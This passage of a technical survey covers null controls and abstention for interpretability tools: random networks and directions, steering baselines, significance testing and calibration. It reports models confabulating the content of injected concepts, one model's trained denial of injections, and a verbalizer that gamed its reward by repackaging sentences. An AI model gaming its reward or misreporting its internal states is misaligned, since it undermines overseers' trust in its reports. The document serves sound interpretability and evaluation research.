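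The tools changed some of Opus's predictions, mostly toward "this edit will have no effect". With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on claims where the edit mattered and rose from 74 to 81 percent where it didn't. In an earlier run, the target had to write a script introduction for the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", and it made up a story about the actor's secret charity work. Changing "Crew" to "Fans" removed the charity work from the story. At the word "Crew", the NLA's output was about a 1960s TV show and didn't mention charity, and the predictor lowered its probability that the edit would matter from 0.34 to 0.20. The predictor had treated the missing explanation as evidence that there was no connection. An explicit abstention might have prevented this mistake, but only if the predictor had treated it as missing information.

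## What the controls have in common and where they differ

The experiments so far differ in what they randomized and what they left unchanged. In table cells with two numbers, the first is for the real case and the second is for the null control.

| Case | Randomized | Left intact | Score | Real / null | What "means nothing" meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray saliency map (Adebayo and colleagues) | all weights | image, architecture | similarity of the two maps | virtually the same map | the network has learned nothing |
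| Top ten sentences in BERT (Bolukbasi and colleagues) | direction | network, sentences | sets in which both readers saw a pattern | 80% / 82% | the direction is arbitrary |
| Part-of-speech probe (Hewitt and Liang) | tags, one per word | ELMo's first layer | accuracy of a linear probe | 97.2% / 71.2% | the labels are arbitrary |
| The same probe on an untrained LSTM | layer weights | word vectors | accuracy of a linear probe | 97.2% / 96.3% | the layers have learned nothing |
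| Autoencoders on random Pythia models (Heap and colleagues) | network weights | text | auto-interpretability | overlapping in the largest model | the network has learned nothing |
| Soft-frozen autoencoder (Korznikov and colleagues) | starting directions | network, trained encoder | auto-interpretability | 0.90 / 0.87 | the directions are mostly arbitrary |
| NLA on Gaussian noise (a forum post) | activation | trained NLA | match of the rebuilt vector with real activations | real higher in all 28 layers | the network would never produce the vector |
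| Passage generator (De Schamphelaere and colleagues) | activation | network | cosine with the target vector | 0.76 / 0.05 | the network would never produce the vector |

The table has no row for activation oracles because every model used to test their confidence had a secret to find. It also leaves out cases where the direction is real but the explanation is wrong. To catch those, researchers need a known answer, such as the planted three-digit codes, and a null control doesn't supply one.

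### Two reasons for a small gap

Every tool in the table has to return something, and several of the scores give credit for plausible output, such as an outline around the main object or a theme that ten sentences share, so output from nulls can score well too. The passage generator's score gives no credit for plausibility, and its gap is one of the widest in the table.

A small gap may come from a lenient score, but it may also arise because the null contains some of what the tool is meant to detect. Examples include the "record" latent in a randomized Pythia model, the similar sentences at the far end of a random direction, and the random tags that a probe can learn word by word.

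Other nulls contain nothing to describe, such as the noise control that Heap and colleagues ran on Pythia, or Gaussian noise given to an NLA as an activation. An explainer should abstain on these inputs. It should still describe the "record" latent, and the researcher should add that an untrained network would have such a latent too.

### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simple stand-in for the network, which should give the same answers as the network to a chosen set of questions. For an explanation e, the error is

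L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. For a probe, the questions are about the labels of activations, and D counts the mistakes. For a circuit, which is a part of the network that is supposed to produce some behavior by itself, the question is what the network outputs when everything outside the circuit is switched off.

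The paper distinguishes four types of failure:

- Estimation error: the result depends on the sample, the random seed or the number of things tested, and would change with more data or a proper correction.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind has a large error.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations have the same, lowest error.
- Mismatch between quantity and claim: the error is low, but it measures something other than what the researcher claims.

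Non-identifiability is the least familiar of these, and the paper illustrates it with a tiny network. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. If one unit is switched off, the network still works through the other. "The network uses A" and "the network uses B" therefore fit these results equally well, and a preference for small circuits can't decide between them. More tests can resolve the ambiguity. If a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1, which the circuit containing only B doesn't predict. The circuit containing only A fails the corresponding test on B, so only the circuit with both units is left.

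The paper puts its analysis of film reviews in a randomized BERT under both estimation error and mismatch. The correlations were estimation error, since correcting for multiple tests removes them. The probe that beat guessing is a case of mismatch, because it measured whether sentiment can be read from the activations, but a reader would take it as a sign that the network had learned about sentiment. The other probing controls and the autoencoders on random Pythia models also belong under mismatch. The paper tends to trace problems with saliency maps to non-identifiability, but the X-ray map fits better under mismatch, because it shows edges in the image and people take it to show what the network learned about bones.

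The random directions in BERT are an example of misspecification, because no short description is likely to fit the dot product across all text, even if one fits the top ten sentences. Gaussian noise is a more extreme case, because no text describes it well. The soft-frozen autoencoders are an example of non-identifiability, since dictionaries held close to different random directions can score about as well as a freely trained one. The NLA explanations are another example, since versions that differ only in using "trademark" or "copyright" rebuild the activation almost equally well.

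Abstention is the natural response only to misspecification. The response to estimation error is more data or a stricter test. When several explanations tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them, which for the tiny network means saying that either pathway suffices. When there is a mismatch, the researcher can keep the tool's output but has to make a weaker claim.

### From 20 draws to 328,000

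To decide whether a gap is more than chance, the paper proposes a randomization test. A researcher runs the same method on B null versions of the network, gets a score from each, and computes

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

The added 1s count the real score as one more draw. If the real network were no different from the nulls, its score would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 ranks, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). With 20 draws, a score that beats them all has a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual 5 percent threshold. If one null matches or beats it, p is 2/21, or about 0.095, and the result fails.

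The test is valid for any number of draws, but a small number limits how low p can go. This matters when researchers run many tests, because a Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. The paper used 100 random copies of BERT, so its lowest possible p-value was 0.0099, which is too high to pass a Bonferroni correction even for the network's 12 layers. For an autoencoder with 16,384 latents, the threshold is 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003. To reach it, a latent would have to score higher than all of at least 327,679 null draws. If each latent needed its own draws, researchers would have to compute more than 5 billion scores, and each auto-interpretability score takes several calls to a language model.

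A researcher can reach the Bonferroni threshold by pooling null scores across latents. Drawing 20 random directions for each of the 16,384 latents gives 327,680 null scores, which is just enough if the researcher compares every latent with all of them. This assumes that the null scores of different latents follow the same distribution. They may not, for example because scores for rarely active latents are noisier, so it is safer to pool only among latents that are active about equally often.

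Another way is to compare maxima. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, looked for latents that were more active when a small language model answered introspective questions than when it wrote recipes or repair instructions. They shuffled the texts between groups 200 times and each time recorded the largest difference in average activation for any latent. The real maximum exceeded all 200 shuffled maxima (p < 0.005). Each shuffled maximum is taken over all the latents, so no further correction is needed. However, a weaker but real difference can easily fall below the shuffled maxima and be missed. Liu applied the same idea to the agreement between dictionaries, but calculated the expected maximum with a formula instead of simulating draws.

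The third way is to accept some false findings and control their share. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most

k × 0.05 / (number of tests)

The procedure then accepts the first k results. If the tests are independent, on average at most 5 percent of the accepted results are false. Suppose 1,000 of the 16,384 latents beat all their null draws. The threshold for k = 1,000 is about 0.003, which can be reached with 327 draws per latent. That is a thousandth of the number Bonferroni requires. Twenty draws per latent would still be too few, because the procedure would accept nothing unless at least 15,604 latents beat all 20.

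None of these methods specifies which null to use, and that choice often matters more than the number of draws. The paper lists several nulls besides full randomization, including re-randomizing one block of layers, stopping training early and rotating the activations at random, and each suits a different question. A random rotation, for example, is a sensible null for a claim about single neurons because it mixes them together, but it is useless for an ordinary linear probe, which can learn to undo it.

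### Random pushes of the same length

The controls above compare what a tool reports. Researchers can also compare what the network does when they change its activations along a direction, using random directions of equal length as the null. They replace an activation x with

x + αd

where d is a direction and α the length of the push. They then measure the change in the network's next-token probabilities, usually as KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changed.

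Gurnee used this kind of null in the 2024 forum post *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*. He replaced activations in the small language model GPT-2 with an autoencoder's reconstructions, and compared the effect with that of random points at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions changed the output 2.2 to 4.5 times as much. This suggested that autoencoders make systematic errors in the directions that most affect the network's output. Some commenters suspected that the baseline was the problem, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a uniformly random change falls mostly in directions that have little effect on the output.

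Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested a better baseline. An earlier baseline pushed the activation toward a randomly generated activation with realistic covariance. That direction is the random activation minus the original one, so the push partly erases the original, and that alone has a large effect. To avoid this, they used the difference between two randomly generated activations. Compared with this baseline, the reconstruction errors no longer looked unusually harmful. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) says that the effect disappears, but Lee and Heimersheim are more careful and report considerable variation between layers.

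The choice of null also changed the results for latents. Pushes along latents' directions always had more effect than uniformly random pushes. Compared with the realistic null, latents from some autoencoders had more effect and latents from others had less. Latents had more effect when they came from autoencoders with fewer latents active at a time. A researcher using only the uniform null would have concluded that all of these autoencoders had found directions that matter to the network.

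The most recent version of this test doesn't ask how much effect a direction has. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, start from the observation that small pushes barely change later layers, while larger ones suddenly do. They measure how far they have to push along one direction, along another, and along a mixture of the two. Suppose each direction alone needs a push of length 1. If a mixture has length a along one and b along the other, they model the point where it takes effect as

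aᵖ + bᵖ = 1

With p = 2, only the total length matters, and an even mixture also takes effect at length 1. If the network responded to each direction separately, p would be very large, and an even mixture would need a length of about 1.41.

The average p in Gemma-2-9B was 2.42 for directions built from pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and 2.28 for frequently active autoencoder latents. It was 2.03 for random directions and 2.05 for the strictest control, which used the same recipe as the concept directions but paired texts at random. For the concept directions, p was also above 2 in five other models. The effect is small, since with p = 2.3 an even mixture has to go only about 5 percent further than a single direction. In an artificial network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and fell toward 2 as the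 researchers rotated away from them, so imprecise directions may partly explain the low p in the language models.

This is an attractive test for meaningless directions because it needs no description or labels. But Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with a high p and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. They tentatively conclude that a p above 2 is necessary for a feature but not sufficient. A value near 2 could therefore give a tool a reason to abstain, but a higher value wouldn't be a reason to trust the tool's explanation.

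### Random directions also change what models write

In steering experiments, researchers add a direction to a model's activations while it writes and look at the text. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) found that a random direction lowered the rate of the target behavior by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at its two strongest settings. This drop would have looked like a steering effect in a comparison with the unsteered model. At the strongest setting, the rate was still 34 points higher with the direction under study than with the random one. However, the comparison used only one random direction, and another might have had a different effect.

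*Many Are My Names* tested 50 random directions per layer. Depending on the layer, 69 to 85 percent of them had no distinct effect, compared with 21 to 26 percent of the selected latents. The other 15 to 31 percent of random directions passed as having a consistent effect, so labeling directions by their steering effect alone would give a high false positive rate.

Controls can match a direction on more than length. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used three nulls for its steering directions. One matched their length, another came from the same examples with shuffled labels, and a third disrupted the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The real directions had an average effect of 0.124 on the paper's scale, while all three nulls had effects near zero. With 20 draws per null, the paper treats its comparison with the nulls' 97.5th percentile as descriptive. By the formula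 above, reaching a p-value of 0.025 would take at least 39 draws.

Random directions can also do a different kind of damage. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three latents at once, the model wrote templates filled with placeholder codes instead of recipes in 7 of 72 outputs. Random directions that distorted the activations equally had this effect in 6 of 2,400 outputs, but they cut the text's variety of words by about a third. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore compare the type of damage instead of treating random directions as harmless.

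### Circuits and algorithms in random networks

Testing explanations by intervening on a network doesn't by itself stop a method from finding too many of them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behavior perfectly. On average, each circuit could be validly interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways. They also tested two candidate algorithms by intervening on the units, and both passed perfectly, in 159 different placements altogether. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the study also found multiple incompatible explanations in random networks.

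*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tests random networks on a more realistic task. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a language model should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this stores the order in which the names appear and uses it to pick the name. To check whether a network implements this algorithm, the researchers train a reversible function, called an alignment map, that rewrites an activation so that one part of it holds the name order. They replace that part with the same part of the activation from another sentence, undo the rewriting and let the network continue. The score is how often the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

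With a powerful non-linear map, Pythia models with random weights scored close to 100 percent on new examples, although they can't do the task. A linear map came close to that score only in the trained model. Much of the score can apparently come from the powerful map itself, just as a probe with a large hidden layer can memorize random tags.

Sutter and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a perfect alignment map exists between any network and any algorithm for its task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites this as a proof about random networks, but the theorem assumes that the network already solves the task. The evidence for random networks comes from the experiments. The proof also doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs. Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the problem in these experiments,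 but it assumes that the network stores its information linearly, which a researcher might have wanted to find out.

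## How to measure abstention in an explainer

If a tool can abstain, researchers have to count both how often it explains an input that means nothing and how often it abstains on an input that has a meaning. Either count alone is of little use, because a tool can score zero on the first by always abstaining and zero on the second by always answering.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

Take 1,000 directions, of which 300 are null and 700 have a known meaning. An explainer that always answers gets 490 of the 700 right. It is wrong about the other 210 and about all the nulls, so only 49 percent of its explanations are right. Suppose the same explainer can now abstain, with these results:

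| Directions | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | 441 | 126 | 133 | 700 |
| Null | – | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| All | 441 | 186 | 373 | 1,000 |

The explainer gives explanations for 627 of the 1,000 directions, so its coverage is 62.7 percent. Of those explanations, 441 are right, so its precision is 70.3 percent and its error rate among answers is 29.7 percent. It explains 60 of the 300 null directions, a false-explanation rate of 20 percent, and abstains on 133 of the 700 meaningful directions, a needless-abstention rate of 19 percent.

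The last figure makes the explainer look slightly worse than it is. The explainer was wrong about 210 meaningful directions when it had to answer, and about 126 when it could abstain. So 84 of the 133 abstentions replaced wrong answers, and only 49 replaced right ones. Researchers can find this split for a real explainer by rerunning the inputs without the option to abstain. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes such a test with language models that had abstained on answerable true-or-false questions. Without the "Unknown" option, the models got 52.5 to 83.4 percent of those questions right, where guessing would give 50 percent. They also abstained more often on true-or-false questions (34.5 percent) than on questions with four options (at most 7.4 percent), so question format alone can cause abstentions.

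Someone also has to decide which free-text answers count as abstentions. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of how language models handle unanswerable questions, uses another model to classify answers, with instructions to count expressions of high uncertainty as well as "I don't know". That rule is too lenient for an explainer, because "Possibly song titles, though the pattern is unclear" might count as an abstention even though it still suggests song titles to the reader. A separate yes-or-no field for "no supported explanation" avoids this problem.

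Precision also depends on how many nulls the researcher put into the test. If the explainer keeps treating each kind of direction in the same way, its two error rates stay at 20 and 19 percent, but coverage and precision change:

| Share of nulls | Coverage | Precision | Precision if it always answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.0% | 77.8% | 70% |
| 10% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 63% |
| 30% | 62.7% | 70.3% | 49% |
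| 50% | 50.5% | 62.4% | 35% |
| 90% | 26.1% | 24.1% | 7% |

Nobody knows what share of the latents in a real dictionary means nothing, so a precision of 70.3 percent on a test set is weak evidence of precision in use. Publishing the results for nulls and for meaningful inputs separately is more useful, because readers can then calculate the precision for whatever share of nulls they think likely.

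### When an answer is worth the risk

How often an explainer should abstain depends on how much damage a wrong explanation does. Suppose a right explanation gains 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and an abstention scores 0. If the explainer is right with probability p, answering gains on average

p − c(1 − p)

This is positive when p > c/(1 + c), so the explainer should answer only when its confidence exceeds 0.5 for c = 1, 0.75 for c = 3, and 0.9 for c = 9.

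With c = 3, the explainer that always answers scores 490 − 3 × 510 = −1,040. With abstention it scores 441 − 3 × 186 = −117, which is much better but still below the 0 it would get by always abstaining. The null directions make the score negative. On 1,000 meaningful directions, the same explainer would score 630 − 3 × 180 = 90. It breaks even when about 13 percent of the directions are null.

The rule goes back to *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which studied pattern recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. In the usual version, an error has a penalty of 1, a rejection has a smaller penalty, and the system should reject whenever its chance of error exceeds the rejection penalty. The scoring above is the same problem with a rejection penalty of 1/(1 + c), or 0.25 when c is 3.

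Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests of language models effectively set c to zero, because a wrong answer and a blank both score 0. The threshold is then zero too, so guessing always pays. They propose to state a confidence threshold t in the question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is the formula above solved for c. (For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

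The penalty for a wrong explanation is often hard to quantify, so later work on selective prediction, the study of models that may decline to predict, either fixes an acceptable error rate among answers and maximizes coverage, or fixes the coverage and minimizes the error rate. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that both targets lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, which is to answer when the expected loss is below a threshold. (Inputs exactly at the threshold may need a coin flip.) But the thresholds can differ. If an auditor tolerates an average error rate of 25 percent, the explainer can give some answers with a confidence below 0.75, because its more confident answers keep the average within that limit. With a penalty of c = 3, each of those answers would lose points on average.

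A risk-coverage curve shows the error rate at every confidence threshold. *SelectiveNet* (2019) credits it to El-Yaniv and Wiener. A researcher sorts the answers by confidence and plots the error rate of the most confident ones as coverage grows. The example explainer's error rate is 29.7 percent at 62.7 percent coverage and 51 percent at full coverage. If it had abstained at random, the rate would have been about 51 percent at any coverage. If it had ranked all 490 right answers first, the rate at 62.7 percent coverage would have been 137/627, or 21.9 percent. So the explainer chose its abstentions fairly well, and better ranking alone could remove at most about 8 more points of error at that coverage.

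Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp plotted a similar curve for activation oracles. With forced choice, at least 90% of the answers in each oracle's most confident half were correct.

### Calibration on answerable inputs

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, typically ten, and compute

sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

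The Brier score is the average of

(confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both.

Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp warn that a constant confidence can produce a low calibration error. Suppose one explainer gives a confidence of 0.7 to all its answers on the 700 meaningful directions and gets 490 right. Its calibration error is zero. Another gives 0.9 to half its answers and gets 315 of those 350 right, and gives 0.5 to the rest and gets 175 right. Its calibration error is also zero, but its Brier score is 0.17, against 0.21 for the first. At a threshold of 0.75, the first abstains on everything, while the second gives 350 answers, 90 percent of them right.

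The second explainer could give the 300 nulls any confidence without changing these numbers. If it gives each null a confidence of 0.1, a threshold of 0.75 keeps the same 350 answers. If it gives each null 0.9, the threshold keeps 650 answers, of which 48.5 percent are right, and the calibration error over all 1,000 directions is 0.27. The two versions are identical on the 700 meaningful directions, so no test on those directions can tell them apart.

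For an unknown input, the chance of a right answer is a product:

P(right) = P(the input has a meaning) × P(right, if it has one)

The chance that an explanation is correct is the chance that the direction means something, multiplied by the chance that the explanation is correct if it does. Calibration on answerable inputs concerns only the second factor. If that factor is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.75, the explainer should abstain when the chance of a null exceeds one in six. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that Chow's rule, if it ignores the first factor and uses only the probabilities of familiar classes, can accept every input that the best rule would reject. The paper proposes adding an estimate of how much more common an input is among familiar inputs than among foreign ones. That estimate requires some idea of what foreign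 inputs look like, which for an explainer depends on which nulls the researcher collects.

### Building the test set

Uniform noise is the easiest null to recognize, because a simple check of its proportions can distinguish it from a real activation. A random vector with the same covariance as real activations would pass that check, though it may still lack their finer regularities.

Another hard null is a direction produced by the same procedure as the meaningful ones. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) made such directions by training probes on shuffled labels. They were testing an earlier claim that a language model can learn, from examples in its prompt, to predict which side of a probe's direction its own activations fall on. Llama-3.1-8B did much better than chance with the original probes, which detected ethical violations in short sentences, but with the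 shuffled ones its accuracy fell close to that of always guessing the more common side. The shuffled directions were just as well defined but no longer matched a property the model could pick up from the sentences.

Activations from a randomized network pose a different problem because the researcher may mislabel them. Given the "record" latent from a randomized Pythia model, an explainer should name the word if asked what the text contains, but abstain if asked what the network has inferred from it. The test set therefore needs a fixed question before researchers decide which inputs are null. A real activation can also be null for a particular question. In the secret-word experiments, a target model with the same fine-tuning but no secret would provide this missing case.

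The meaningful vectors in the test need known answers, which researchers can plant, as with the three-digit codes and the secret words. Some of these vectors also need to look unusual. If every meaningless vector looks unusual and every meaningful one looks ordinary, an explainer can get a perfect score by abstaining on anything unfamiliar.

In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned language models to report when someone had added a concept vector to their activations, and included random vectors among the training examples. The fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B correctly rejected 94 percent of random vectors that were as long as the concept vectors. But it detected far fewer concept vectors when they were computed by other standard methods. For three of those methods, it reported only 1, 3 and 9 percent, compared with 89 percent for the kind used in training. Detection depended almost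 entirely on how closely a vector aligned with that kind. Some of the other vectors may have represented their concepts badly, so not every miss was a needless abstention. Even so, a test with random vectors as its only nulls would have greatly overstated the model's ability to tell meaningful directions from meaningless ones.

A better test set would include both meaningful and meaningless vectors, with ordinary and unusual examples of each. The vector produced by "king" minus "man" plus "woman", for example, would be unusual but meaningful. Researchers could also run a simple baseline on the same inputs that abstains based only on a vector's length and its distance from typical activations. If the explainer does no better than this baseline, the test provides no evidence that the explainer can recognize meaning.

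### Asking a model about injected concepts

In one well-studied experiment, "nothing there" is sometimes the right answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published by Anthropic in 2025, asked Claude models to explain their own activations. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To make the vector for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activation on the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activation for other words. Lindsey added this vector to the model's activations on some trials and added nothing on others.

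A trial counted as a success if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly and wrote coherently. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent.

Opus 4.1 reported random vectors only when they were much stronger, with the same length as a concept vector at four times the usual strength, and then in only 9 of 100 trials. The words it gave for random vectors and for reversed concept vectors, such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", followed no visible pattern. It was right that Lindsey had injected something, but it probably made up the content. The best answer would have been "yes, but I can't tell what". Counting only yes and no answers would score that answer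 the same as a "yes" with made-up content.

Others have since repeated the experiment on open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looks for the responsible parts of the network, and Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, used models that also receive an image.

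| Model | Injections reported | Concept named correctly | False alarms without injection | Random vectors reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 4–54%, by layer | 1–14%, by layer | 0 of 30 | – |
| Gemma-3-27B (Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues) | 44.7% | 34.7% | 3 of 972 | 0 of 150 |
| InternVL3.5-8B (Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues) | 8.7% | 0.7% | 150 of 151 | 2.0% |
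| Gemma-3-27B before post-training (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*) | about 40% | – | 42.3% | – |

The last row shows why a hit rate should be reported with a false-alarm rate. Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, it reported injections about as often when there were none as when there were some. Lindsey found the same problem in Claude models at that stage.

A model that raises no false alarms can still confabulate. In 4,733 cases, Qwen3-235B reported an injection but named the wrong concept, and in 74.8 percent of them its answer was "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual without detecting what it is. If it had detected the concept, its wrong guesses should have resembled that concept.

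Inj
ection could also produce these reports by making a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no, and Opus 4.1 didn't say yes more often. But *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that injections in another model raised the score of "yes" equally for questions about injections and for questions like whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases had a correlation of 0.999. Lederman and Mahowald used control questions closer to the original question. At one setting, injections made Qwen claim in 29 percent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3 percent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than for the original question at that setting, so a general tendency to say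 yes explains only part of the effect there.

Singh and colleagues tested whether models merely notice that something is odd. They added text to the prompt, such as an instruction to be obsessed with a certain concept, without changing the activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had seemed to detect injections with very few false alarms, often reported an injection anyway. Even when the models had a separate answer for manipulated text, they couldn't reliably distinguish it from an injection. The original control trials couldn't have revealed this problem because they contained nothing unusual.

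The wording of the prompt and the choice of null can greatly change the false-alarm rate. With the standard prompt, Gemma gave 3 false alarms in 972 trials. With a reworded prompt, it reported an injected thought for 93 percent of pictures of objects, though nobody had injected anything. It said the thought was "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. InternVL3.5-8B made the same mistake with the standard prompt on all 150 pictures of objects but not on a plain gray image, so a test that used only gray images as nulls would have given it a false-alarm rate of zero.

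Needless abstention is harder to measure in these experiments. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports a version in which the researchers wrote the start of Gemma's answer, up to "The thought is about". Gemma then named the concept in 57.7 percent of trials, although it reported an injection in only 39.5 percent when it was free to say no. Needless abstention accounts for at most part of the difference, because adding a vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely even if the model hasn't detected the injection.

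Gemma's failure to report injections seems to come partly from a trained habit of denial. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusals from its activations, Gemma reported 63.8 percent of injections instead of 10.8 percent at a lower strength, and its false alarm rate rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. That is a large improvement when injections and controls are equally common, but if only one trial in 100 contained an injection, about 92 percent of the modified model's reports would be false alarms.

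## How to train an explainer to abstain

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe directions in words. Every direction in their training set came with a description, so the explainer had no examples of when to abstain.

### A trained explainer and what it learns

The directions came from sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, and the descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database of mostly machine-written labels. The main explainer is a copy of Llama-3.1-8B itself. Its prompt is a question such as "What does [vector] mean at layer 12?", in which the direction v takes the place of a word's embedding. Training minimizes

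−log p(E | v, ℓ)

where E is the description and ℓ the layer. The loss is 0 if the explainer gives E a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls.

Li and colleagues tested the explainer on 1,550 new latents. A language model judged how similar the explainer's descriptions were to Neuronpedia's. Li and colleagues also scored the descriptions by simulation, as Bills and colleagues did for neurons. They then tested the explainer on two kinds of input that were not in its training, whole activations and differences between two activations. All scores are multiplied by 100.

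| Source of the description | Similarity to label | Simulator: latents | Simulator: activations | Simulator: differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained explainer | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Label of the most similar training latent | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Untrained copy, best of five settings | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Neuronpedia label | 100 | 43.3 | – | – |

The explainer therefore does more than look up the nearest label, and its descriptions predict activations at least as well as the labels do. But these results cover only vectors that mean something.

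Suppose that before training, the explainer answers "no supported explanation" with a probability of 0.05 for every direction. Every training example has a description as its target, so training lowers this probability, and the loss is lowest when it is zero. The training data don't specify what to write about a random direction. But the explainer was never trained to abstain on any direction, so it will most likely describe that one too.

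Another task in the same paper shows that explainers can learn to give a negative answer. While a model read "Paris is the capital of", the researchers replaced an activation with the matching one from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the output would change. They balanced the examples so that the output stayed the same in about half of them. On a score that weights "changed" and "unchanged" equally, the trained explainer reached 80.2 out of 100, compared with 24.4 for an untrained copy. However, an explainer trained without the activation still reached 76.5, so it could learn most of the task from the prompt text. An explainer trained to abstain could also rely on the wrong cue.

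### Why reconstruction can't teach abstention

The reconstruction reward used to train a natural language autoencoder discourages abstention. So although the autoencoder doesn't need labels, adding random vectors to its training wouldn't be enough to teach it to abstain.

Suppose the verbalizer writes "nothing" for every null vector. If the vectors have length 1 and point in uniformly random directions, they average to zero. By the formula from Lek and colleagues, the lowest possible loss is then 2 − 2 × 0 = 2, the worst value the formula can give.

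Any text that shifts this average lowers the loss. In three dimensions, the verbalizer could write "up" or "down" depending on the sign of the third entry. The "up" vectors average (0, 0, ½), so the loss drops to 2 − 2 × ½ = 1. In 5,120 dimensions, describing the sign of one entry lowers the loss only to about 1.98. But the verbalizer could instead name the nearest of 131,072 latents. That latent typically has a cosine of about 0.06 with a random direction, so naming it lowers the loss to 1.88. Training would then reward the verbalizer for describing noise as, say, a faint trace of legal language.

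Answering "nothing" has no advantage over inventing an explanation, since both give a loss of about 2. Drawing the null vectors with the covariance of real activations changes little, because v and −v remain equally likely and the average is still zero. With Flow-NLA, "nothing" might improve the score somewhat by indicating to the reconstructor that the vector isn't an ordinary activation, but also naming the nearest latent should improve it more.

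Researchers could include "nothing" as an answer in the warm start. The penalty for drifting from the warm start would then help preserve that answer, though the reward would still discourage it.

Changing the reward effectively is difficult. Dingeto tried to reward the Qwen NLA's verbalizer for making claims that the reconstruction depends on. The reward went up, but a separate check of individual claims showed no improvement. The verbalizer had merged and repackaged its sentences, which changed what the metric counted.

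### Labels for "no supported explanation"

The most direct method is to add null vectors to the supervised training set with the label "no supported explanation". If they make up 30 percent of the examples, an explainer that can't distinguish them from the rest does best by giving that answer a probability of 0.3 every time. This adds an average of 0.61 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) to the loss. Using any cue that separates the two groups lowers the loss, so training pushes the explainer to find one.

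The explainer should output a yes-or-no decision to abstain before it writes a description. Otherwise, it can abstain just because the same description can be worded in many ways. Suppose an explainer gives "no supported explanation" a probability of 0.2 and splits the other 0.8 evenly over ten phrasings of the same description. Each phrasing has a probability of only 0.08, so abstaining is the most likely single output, even though the total probability that the direction has a meaning is 0.8.

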